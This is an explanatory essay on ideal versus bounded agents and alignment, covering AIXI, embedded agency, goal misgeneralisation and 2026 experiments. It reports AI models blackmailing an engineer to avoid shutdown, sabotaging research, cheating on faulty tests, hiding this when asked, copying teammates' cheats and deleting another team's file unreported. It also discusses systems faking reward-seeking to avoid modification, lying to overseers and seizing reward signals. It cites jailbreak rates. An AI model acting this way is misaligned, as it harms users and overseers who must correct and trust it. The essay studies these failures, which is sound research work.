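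AIXI faces a similar obstacle because it has to decide which of its actions has the highest value. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* says that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. This isn't a problem when AIXI is outside the world, because its hypotheses take its actions as given and only have to predict how the world responds. But a program can't simulate a world that contains a second AIXI, because it would have to compute the second AIXI's choices.

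Demski and Garrabrant explain that without realizability, AIXI still predicts almost as well as the best program on its list, but its posterior may never settle. Suppose the button agent considers only success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, but the true rate is about 0.613. In the long run the evidence favours neither hypothesis, so the agent swings for ever between near certainty of one and near certainty of the other. All known results about how well AIXI acts, as opposed to predicts, assume realizability.

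### What changes inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant use the term *embedded agency* for the situation of agents like Emmy, who lives inside a world too large for her to model in detail. The difficulty is partly a shortage of memory, though a compact description of the world, such as the laws of physics, might still fit in the memory she has. But a complete model of the world would also include Emmy, and the world may react to what she predicts. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road while the builders read the map and build the road somewhere else. No amount of memory would make the map accurate, so this part of the difficulty comes from self-reference.

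The world can also damage an agent that is part of it. Researchers often call this the *anvil problem*, after the worry that AIXI would see no harm in dropping an anvil on its own head. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave.

Suppose AIXI controls a robot that can visit either a safe room, which is worth 3, or a radioactive room. Cleaning the radioactive room is worth 10, but on half its visits the robot smashes equipment instead, which is worth −20. The radioactive room is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average, so the safe room is the better choice. If AIXI's records contain what the robot actually did, AIXI learns that cleaning is good and smashing is bad. It therefore plans to clean, values the radioactive room at 10 and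 keeps going back. AIXI plans its actions but never predicts them, so it doesn't learn from the accidents that its plan may fail.

More computing power would not help the robot. Wyeth describes a fix that he and Hutter invented, in which the agent recalculates at every step what it had meant to do. It can then treat any difference between its intended and actual actions as something the world does, and learn to predict it. This works only if the robot survives the accident, because a robot destroyed by an anvil has no later experience to learn from.

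A third difficulty is *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Suppose a button works only if a distant digit of π is even. An ideal agent calculates the digit. A bounded agent that can't do the calculation might sensibly give the button a 1/2 probability of working, but the standard Bayesian rules allow only 0 or 1.

Logical uncertainty also interferes with learning. Bayes' theorem requires the likelihood that each hypothesis gives to the evidence, so an agent that can't work out what a hypothesis predicts can't tell how much to raise or lower its probability. An agent that put a prior on mathematical statements and updated it with each new proof would face another problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable set of probabilities agrees with every consequence of a rich enough theory, so the prior would contain no correct hypothesis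 and the agent's beliefs could swing wildly as proofs came in. *Logical induction*, a method from Garrabrant and colleagues, sets a lower standard, based on the idea that an agent need only avoid losing bets that someone could find quickly.

This difficulty comes from limited resources. Unlimited computation removes it but creates a new problem for an agent that knows its own code.

### Knowing what you will do

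Suppose such an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants only money. From its code, it can work out that it will take the $10. Taking the $5 then has a probability of 0, and the usual formula for what would happen if it did so breaks down:

$$P(\text{gets \$5} \mid \text{takes \$5}) = \frac{P(\text{gets \$5 and takes \$5})}{P(\text{takes \$5})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. If it found this proof, it would take the $5. The claim "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" would then be true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The agent's axioms can therefore prove that if the whole statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, which also creates the Löbian obstacle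 to trusting a successor, the statement is then provable. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

A little doubt about its own actions keeps the agent from dividing by zero, but doesn't guarantee sensible answers. In another example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a damaged version of itself to do many other foolish things, so going right looks bad. If that is why it goes left, it has made a mistake that more computation won't correct.

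### An agent that predicts its own actions

An agent that predicted its own actions could learn that it misbehaves in radioactive rooms. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* analyses *joint AIXI*, which applies the universal prior to the whole record of its actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with its reward. Unlike AIXI's hypotheses, which predict only percepts, joint AIXI's hypotheses also predict its actions, so those actions are evidence about which hypothesis is true.

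Joint AIXI's hypotheses still cannot compute its choices, so none of them describes the whole record correctly. The paper therefore considers the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

In a world where each percept copies the last action, the agent sees a 0 after playing 0 and a 1 after playing 1. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, because a short copying program always gives the correct percept a probability of 1. But there is a sequence of actions, which no program can produce, for which joint AIXI never learns the rule. However long the sequence runs, the probability joint AIXI gives to the next percept copying the action keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1.

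A small change to the prior prevents this failure. Some programs print part of the record and then stop, so the probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than 1. Suppose joint AIXI gives 0.54 to the copied symbol and 0.06 to the other. The missing 0.4 belongs to programs that print nothing more. *Normalising* the prior means dividing both numbers by their total of 0.6, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. With a normalised prior, joint AIXI's predictions provably approach certainty in every deterministic world that keeps producing percepts, even against an adversary.

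The button succeeds only some of the time, so it is not deterministic. Whether joint AIXI can learn nondeterministic worlds against an adversary is an open problem, though the paper describes success as unlikely. It is also not known whether the original failure would happen in practice, because joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce the peculiar sequence that the proof requires. The results concern prediction, so they don't establish that joint AIXI would act well.

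### Reasoning about equals

Game theorists face the same difficulty when players reason about one another. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives nonzero probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition, called a *grain of truth*, is realizability applied to other players.

The condition is hard to meet. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of strategies that the other might use. If Alice's best strategy is not on Bob's list, he can add it. But this changes his beliefs and perhaps his own best strategy, which may now be missing from Alice's list. If she adds it, her best strategy may change too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by a team mostly at Google, identifies this circularity as the core of the problem.

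The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to any beliefs about that set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from Kalai and Lehrer. Two people repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each strategy is to cooperate until some chosen round, or until anyone defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, a best reply is also in the set. This solves the problem for one known game with a very narrow set of strategies.

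A *reflective oracle* allows a much more general solution. It answers questions such as "is the probability that this program prints heads greater than *p*?", and the program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

Random answers prevent the paradox of the road map. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own chance of printing heads is greater than 1/2, then prints tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never prints heads, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the program always prints heads, so that answer is also wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints heads with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

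Alice can therefore ask the oracle what Bob is likely to do instead of simulating him. If they tried to simulate each other, neither simulation would finish. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program's guesses about its answers eventually settle. It also proves that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle, because its random answers remove too much information.

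Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies for every reasonable prior over the set. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such priors end up close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, each player picks a side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Players who care almost entirely about the present round eventually choose each side about half the time, although they are not designed to randomise.

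Players who don't know the game's rules, or even that other players exist, need to explore more than an ideal Bayesian would. Wyeth and colleagues have each player use *Thompson sampling*, picking a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability and acting for a while as if it were true. Over time, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best reply approaches 1.

These results require all the players to use the same reflective oracle, and many different ones are possible. Wyeth and colleagues say this assumption is hard to justify, although it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. It seems least convincing for rival AI systems from different companies. It is much easier to accept for a single agent predicting itself.

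### Treating your own choice as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends these ideas to agents whose hypotheses are whole "universes", which produce the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Such an agent updates its beliefs about both itself and the world each time it acts. If the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent in it, its predictions about itself and others converge to the truth.

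This can change how the agent treats others like it. Suppose two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the other player is an exact copy of itself and will make the same choice. Otherwise, the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice,

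$$\text{value of cooperating} = 0.5\times 3 + 0.5\times\frac{3+0}{2} = 2.25$$

$$\text{value of defecting} = 0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times\frac{5+1}{2} = 2$$

The agent cooperates. It would defect if it thought the chance of facing a copy was below 3/7, or about 43%. An agent that follows causal decision theory defects even when it is certain that it faces a copy, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice.

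The universal prior makes this kind of reasoning more natural, because a universe with two copies of one program takes fewer bits to describe than a universe with two unrelated programs. The paper proves that under this prior, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment. Someone who rejects evidential decision theory can accept this result and still deny that it gives the agent a reason to cooperate.

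The paper also introduces a new oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the predictions of a universal prior over programs that can consult the same oracle. A reflective oracle can assign the probability that a program never prints anything to any outputs. The new oracle instead leaves that probability out, as Solomonoff's prior does, but it requires all agents to share one prior and limits how many times each can consult it per action. The agents can therefore plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

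An agent that predicts accurately can still behave badly, because it can hold dogmatic beliefs like those in the previous section. The paper proves that any set of deterministic strategies, however poor, can be stable under some beliefs of this kind.

Self-prediction can also make an agent too timid. Wyeth describes an agent that swims well and wants to reach another island. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, drowning −100 and staying 0. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it would let itself sink after jumping in, then jumping is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. It stays on the shore and never discovers that it would have swum. AIXI would plan to jump in and swim, and would then do it. But the same confidence in its future actions makes AIXI go back into the radioactive room.

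Wyeth therefore sees a trade-off between an agent trusting its future actions and learning that something may corrupt them. He proposed a theorem that a self-predicting agent acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep choosing the same way. He has since found a gap in the proof and doubts the theorem is true as stated.

### Repairing the ideal without limiting it

Reflective oracles largely answer the objection that an ideal Bayesian agent can't reason consistently about a world that contains equally powerful agents. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI with a reflective oracle as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. This agent's actions are no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so it regains realizability. A program can also approximate the agent ever more closely, although nobody can tell how close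 the approximation is.

This repair does not fit the agent into a physical world. Wyeth points out that any agent inside a world with limited computing power must have limited computing power too, so a theory of embedded agents with unlimited computing power risks being a "theory of nothing". One could instead study bounded agents as their computing power grows without limit, but the outcome may depend on how fast the rest of the world's computing power grows alongside theirs.

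Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because they think embedded agents face problems that are "different in kind" from approximating Bayesian updating over a good list of hypotheses. They don't object merely because nobody can run it, since they think an impractical theory can still explain something useful, as theories in computer science often do. An agent with a reflective oracle still knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it never has to decide what is worth thinking about.

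This objection seems right about limited resources, though the oracle results have weakened it considerably for self-reference. Wyeth, who is enthusiastic about AIXI, no longer believes its theory can directly address bounded reasoning. He also thinks the critics set a very high bar, because a full theory of bounded embedded agents would come close to a design for superintelligence. Some researchers try to assign probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations, but Wyeth says their best proposals take exponential time. He finds *infra-Bayesianism* more promising. It looks for learning algorithms with provable guarantees instead of putting probabilities on those results.

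An agent with unlimited computation would not need a calculator or a notebook, and would gain nothing by making itself think faster. A real agent may benefit greatly from all three, but it has to judge whether to trust a faster version of itself without being able to work out everything that version would do.

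## Which alignment problems come only from limited reasoning?

Unlimited computation removes some alignment problems. An ideal agent doesn't, on average, overestimate the value of the option it ranks highest, and it doesn't drift from its goal through small errors in rewriting itself. It also can't learn the wrong goal in training, but this is because its utility function is part of its definition, not because it has unlimited computation. A neural network starts with no goal, and training adjusts it until its behaviour scores well. Any goal it ends up with is a by-product of those adjustments and may not be the one its developers rewarded.

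### Goals learned from examples

*Inner misalignment* means that a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system learns a goal that fits every training example but differs from the intended goal in new situations, where the system is still capable enough to pursue the learned goal.

Suppose developers train a network to press buttons. A success is worth 3 to them and a failure −5. Good buttons succeed with probability 0.8, so pressing one is worth 1.4 on average, while bad buttons succeed with probability 0.4, so pressing one is worth −1.8. In every training example, the good buttons have a green light and the bad ones have a red light. The network learns to press only the good buttons and gets a perfect score. Then the developers move it to a factory where the colours are reversed, and it presses the bad buttons.

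The network's first press in the new factory is consistent with at least three explanations. The network might want successes and wrongly believe that green lights mark good buttons, in which case it will stop once it has seen enough failures. It might want to press buttons with green lights, in which case the failures give it no reason to stop, and it might even repaint the red lights green. Or it might have no goal, only a habit of pressing when it sees green. It would then keep pressing but leave the red lights alone.

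Better reasoning would correct the false belief but not the goal. A network whose goal is to press buttons with green lights would become better at finding them, and if it could rewrite itself, it would protect that goal as the realistic agent does. Inner misalignment therefore disappears if developers build an ideal agent with the right utility function, but it can remain when a trained system becomes more capable.

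An ideal value learner could also start from the training examples alone. It would consider two hypotheses, that the developers want successes and that they want green buttons pressed. If it found these equally likely, and pressing a bad button with a green light was worth −1.8 under the first and 1 under the second, the expected value of pressing would be (−1.8 + 1)/2 = −0.4. It would leave the button alone or ask. The examples are as ambiguous for this agent as for a network, but the agent would remain uncertain about what the developers want, whereas training may leave a network with one interpretation and no doubt about it.

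### Inconsistency and adversarial inputs

An ideal agent judges every situation by the same utility function. It may behave differently in a test than in real use, but only because it expects different consequences. A trained system can behave differently for much less sensible reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

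Kutasov and colleagues suggest that safety training had shaped the character called Claude, and that under other names the model relied instead on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text, including science fiction. The name doesn't affect whether sabotage does harm, so it is hard to explain this behavior by a single set of values.

Inconsistency can be costly, which is a reason to expect less of it in more capable systems. Suppose a system prefers plan A to plan B when A has one name, but prefers B when A has another, and will pay $1 to switch to the plan it prefers. Anyone who can rename A can collect $1 with every change. A system that noticed this would have a reason to settle on one ranking, but it could settle on the worse one.

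*Adversarial inputs* are inputs someone designs to make a system fail. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. The rate is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker who made 50 of them would have about a 51% chance of at least one success against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon.

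Odd wording wouldn't trick an ideal agent, because the agent would treat it as evidence of what the writer wants. But the agent might still help an attacker whose forged credentials were indistinguishable from a real researcher's. Better reasoning stops an agent from misreading evidence, but the agent can still be fooled when it has too little evidence.

### Does a trained system want reward?

Inner misalignment would fade as AI improved if capable systems came to pursue whatever their training rewarded. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes that premise, arguing that reward shapes a trained system without becoming its goal.

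A simple example shows how reward does this. Let θ be a number inside a network that sets its probability of pressing a button, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−θ</sup>). After a press that earns reward *r*, a basic training method changes θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\,(1-p)$$

where α sets the size of the change. Suppose θ starts at 0, so the network presses half the time, and α is 1. A press that earns a reward of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of pressing to about 62%. A press that earns nothing leaves θ unchanged.

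The reward only determines how much the training method changes the network. The network doesn't have to represent the reward or pursue it. The method also strengthens only actions that the network takes. If the network never holds a piece of paper in front of the camera that measures its reward, it never receives the extra reward for doing so, and training doesn't directly teach it the trick. But AIXI can work out in advance that the trick would increase its reward.

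Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. He limits his argument to *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust behaviour directly, as in the example, without first building a model of the world to plan with. Developers use such methods to train language models.

This argument is a good answer to the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward optimizers by definition, but it is weaker as a prediction about future systems. A training method that does no planning can still produce a network that plans, and such a network might aim for reward. Language models also learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so if they sometimes act to get it, reinforcement learning can strengthen that tendency.

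### Would longer and more varied training help?

Drawing on discussions with Michael Cohen, Cole Wyeth argues in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* that competent systems may well come to pursue reward. Today's models don't receive rewards while they work for users, but Wyeth expects developers to let them keep learning over long tasks. A competent system could then probably infer how well it was doing from the changes to itself, and developers might even show it its rewards.

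Wyeth describes three ways in which a system that got high rewards in training could still end up pursuing something else:

1. **Deployment differs from training.** Developers might stop using rewards to update the system in the same way, so that whatever it was aiming for no longer makes sense, and it does something unpredictable.
2. **The system changes its mind about reward.** As it becomes superintelligent, it might reflect on itself and stop caring about reward, perhaps because it realises that reward is just another part of the physical world. It could go on earning reward to avoid being changed, then act on its new goal at the first good opportunity.
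3. **The system never wanted reward.** It might have learned a proxy that matched reward very closely. It would seem to pursue reward through several deployments, until a new year, a new president or a very strange prompt made the two come apart.

Wyeth worries less than he once did about a change of mind, and much less about a hidden proxy. Developers reward a system for success on a very wide range of tasks, and the kind of task changes several times during training. Neural networks are only dangerous if they generalise well, and he expects a network that generalises well to behave more and more like AIXI. He also asks why a new date that could disrupt the system's goal wouldn't disrupt its abilities too.

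Varied training eliminates many proxies. Suppose each new kind of task has a 10% chance of exposing a particular proxy, because pursuing the proxy earns less reward on that task than pursuing the real goal. After 100 kinds of task, the chance that none of them has exposed the proxy is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. But no number of tasks will expose a proxy that differs from reward only in situations that developers never include in training. These situations may include the most important ones, such as a real chance to escape human control.

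Wyeth's comparison between goals and abilities also seems to overlook a difference between them. If a new date made a system's beliefs inaccurate, its predictions would start to fail and it could correct its beliefs. But if the date changed its goal, nothing it observed would count as an error by the new goal's standard. His argument is more persuasive against contrived goals, such as one that reverses in 2027, than against simple ones like pressing buttons with green lights.

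A system that robustly pursued reward would no longer be inner misaligned, but it would still be unsafe because it would have the same reason as AIXI to seize its reward signal. Wyeth agrees that a system is dangerous by default whether or not it robustly pursues reward. On this view, greater capability would replace inner misalignment with a problem that perfect reasoning doesn't remove.

### How far alignment training carries over

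Several experiments from 2026 tested whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others. Kutasov and colleagues started from earlier findings that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in these dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

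| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | 3% |
| 85 million tokens with ethical reasons | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people about their own dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much direct training, even though the advice looked the least like the test. The model trained on it also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas similar to the test had improved the test scores without making the model behave better in general, which could lead developers to think the model is safer than it is.

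These results suggest that weak reasoning wasn't the main cause of the blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 had written the advice itself, given some guidance and the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. So it could already reason well about such dilemmas when asked to advise someone else, and training made it use that reasoning when it had to act.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

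In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that reinforcement learning itself had broad effects. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. A comparison model received only the usual data, with the same amount of computation. The model trained on the new data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three.

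In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health for the 5%. The model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating in computer code. The broader training also made a model harder to push into bad behaviour with adversarial prompts. It seemed to protect against later harmful training too, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the protection may not have come from the new conversations.

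If a model had a single goal that governed all its behaviour, its scores on different alignment tests should rise and fall together. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation between tests of only 0.107, where 1 would mean that every test ranked the models in the same order. This is more than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common, but it looks more like a collection of loosely related tendencies than one goal. (Noisy tests would also lower the correlation.)

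Others at Anthropic are less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. However, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

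These findings are compatible, because training can carry over to dozens of tests and still leave gaps elsewhere. The kind of training also clearly matters. An ideal agent given a new utility function would apply it everywhere at once, so its designers would not have to check how far the change had spread.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how the same model behaves around different agents, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

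Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. If the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

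This looks like imitation, but an ideal agent that only wanted its work accepted might also start cheating after it saw a cheat succeed, because the label is evidence that cheating gets work accepted. Some of the results fit that explanation. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do it.

Other results are harder to explain in this way. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record cheated anyway. Agents were also much more likely to copy cheats written by other agents than cheats written by the experimenters (48 of 84, against 11 of 84). Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that any cheat in the record also shows them a method that works. Learned habits of following a group and copying examples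 would produce both effects.

The effect was also fragile. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on a second problem. These experiments didn't change the models' weights, the numbers that training sets, so seeing a cheat must have brought out tendencies the models already had.

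The tendencies differ between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Wrong goal or weak reasoning?

Gray Swan's tracker compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

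The ranking doesn't establish that greater capability reduces cheating, because the models also come from companies that train them differently. An earlier test by the UK's AI Security Institute gives little sign that capability alone is enough to prevent cheating. All five models it tested on hacking tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the test, gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute attributes cheating largely to how developers train a model, and not only to how capable it is.

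Which model cheats more also depends on the test. In the institute's results, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated slightly less than GPT-5.5, but Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may copy few cheats because it has trouble carrying them out. Weak reasoning can therefore make a model look honest as well as dishonest.

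Even when an agent clearly cheats, the cause can be unclear. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent may not have cared about the other team, or it may have failed to work out that the team needed the file. The score is the same in both cases, but better reasoning would help only in the second.

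The cause of the cheating also affects what the score predicts. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a warning that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. That is a reasonable worry if the cheating comes from a stable goal. If it comes from a habit that depends on the setting, it may not appear when the stakes are higher, but good behaviour on minor tasks doesn't guarantee good behaviour on important ones either.

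Researchers can separate these causes by correcting a possible misunderstanding and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Vaid came close to this in one experiment by adding a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty, which gave agents less reason to think that passing it was part of the job. With the note, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, from 61% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A misunderstanding about the test could therefore explain about half of the copying by GPT-4.1 and Terra, but little of Luna's. The agents that still copied the cheat might have wanted to pass the test or been following a habit, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

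## What should this mean for research priorities?

More capable models will probably be less likely to copy a cheat through misunderstanding their task, but greater capability won't help if a model copies the cheat because its goal is to pass the test. This suggests that researchers should work first on the problems an ideal agent would still have. Yudkowsky and Wentworth have both argued for versions of this rule.

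### Chess on an imaginary computer

In Yudkowsky's version, which he calls *unbounded analysis*, researchers imagine a computer far larger than anyone could build and look for a program that would solve the problem on it. His main example is chess. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that someone was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before, whereas the next position in chess depends on what the opponent decides.

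In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could play chess perfectly. It lists every way the game could go. The list is finite because a long enough run of moves without a capture or a pawn move ends the game in a draw. The machine marks each finished game as a win, draw or loss, then works backwards. A position is winning if at least one move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent, and losing if every move leads to one that is winning for the opponent. This method doesn't require predicting the opponent's reply, because it covers every possible reply.

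No real computer could finish this search. It took another 47 years and new ideas, such as ways to skip irrelevant moves, before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. So a solution for an unlimited computer can come decades before a practical one. But Yudkowsky argues that people who can't describe even the unlimited solution are confused about what the task involves, as Poe was. He thinks people are this confused about alignment, because nobody knows how to write a program that would be a benevolent AI even on an unlimited computer.

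### What cheap computation leaves over

*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (Wentworth, 2020) starts with the example of a road trip across the United States. Drivers of petrol cars don't plan their route around refuelling, because petrol stations are everywhere, but drivers of electric cars might have to plan around charging stations. In general, the hardest part of a problem shapes the solution most, so it makes sense to work on that part first.

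Computing power and data are becoming cheaper, so Wentworth thinks researchers can leave any problem that more of them would solve until later. He includes prediction because, with enough of both, we basically know how to predict as well as possible, either by Bayesian updating on detailed models of physics or by approximating Solomonoff's method. He then asks what would still go wrong if an AI modelled the world that well. He doesn't expect anyone to build such an AI, but he expects the remaining problems to be the hard ones.

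In the example of the diamond in the vault, developers could spend years improving the part of the AI that predicts the camera's pictures and still not know how to get an honest answer about whether the diamond is there. Wentworth says data scientists know this difficulty from ordinary work. Once they have turned a client's problem into a prediction problem, they can try algorithms until one works. But clients rarely bring them prediction problems, and the hard part is putting the problem in that form.

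Donald Hobson, a commenter on the essay, argues that starting with unlimited computation also lets researchers solve one part of a problem without solving the rest. He expects most good practical algorithms to approach some simple ideal as computing power grows, and the ideal is often easier to find than the algorithms themselves. Exhaustive search, for instance, is much simpler than the method that trains neural networks.

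### Where the rule can mislead

John Maxwell, another commenter, objects that some problems appear only in the ideal case. His example is the malign prior, in which the inhabitants of a simulated universe mislead a predictor. Existing algorithms don't have this problem. He suspects the important question is whether every algorithm would develop such a problem as it grew more powerful, or only one particular algorithm would.

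Wentworth replies that a problem can't become harder when designers have more computing power, because they don't have to use it:

$$\text{solutions with limited computation} \;\subseteq\; \text{solutions with unlimited computation}$$

If designers can avoid the malign prior by not using Solomonoff's method, the problem is easy in both settings. The lack of any known solution, even with unlimited computation, is better evidence that a problem is hard than the failure of one algorithm.

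This reply seems right, but it also limits what an ideal agent's failures can show. AIXI would seize its reward signal, but designers with unlimited computation could instead build an agent that judges predicted futures by its present values. Reward tampering therefore counts as hard only if the alternatives to AIXI fail too. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem meets this stricter standard for one kind of value learning, because it applies to every method that uses only a person's behaviour and assumes nothing about how she chooses.

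Assuming that the AI has unlimited computation can also overstate how hard the overseer's task is. The button agent with the mistyped payoff gains (1 − 4*d*)/3 by lying to its builder, where *d* is the chance that she detects the lie. Suppose she would catch an ideal agent 10% of the time and a real system 40%. The ideal agent would gain 0.2 by lying, but the real system would lose 0.2, so it would tell the truth. Wentworth's argument covers only computing power that the designers can decline to use.

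An idealisation can also assume a difficulty away. An agent that can simulate its successor exactly can easily decide whether to trust it. But exact simulation requires the agent to be bigger than its successor, so the model doesn't cover an agent that builds something more capable than itself. Yudkowsky recommends stating exactly what the model left out and adding it as a requirement. In this case, the agent must be able to approve a successor whose actions it can't predict.

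He also warns against using a symbol to stand in for the unsolved part of a problem. A programmer could write a chess program that always picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and use random numbers until somebody works out how to calculate goodness. The program would draw the board and accept moves, but it would choose its own moves at random. A formula for a safe AI is incomplete in the same way if one of its terms stands for human values and nobody can say how to compute it.

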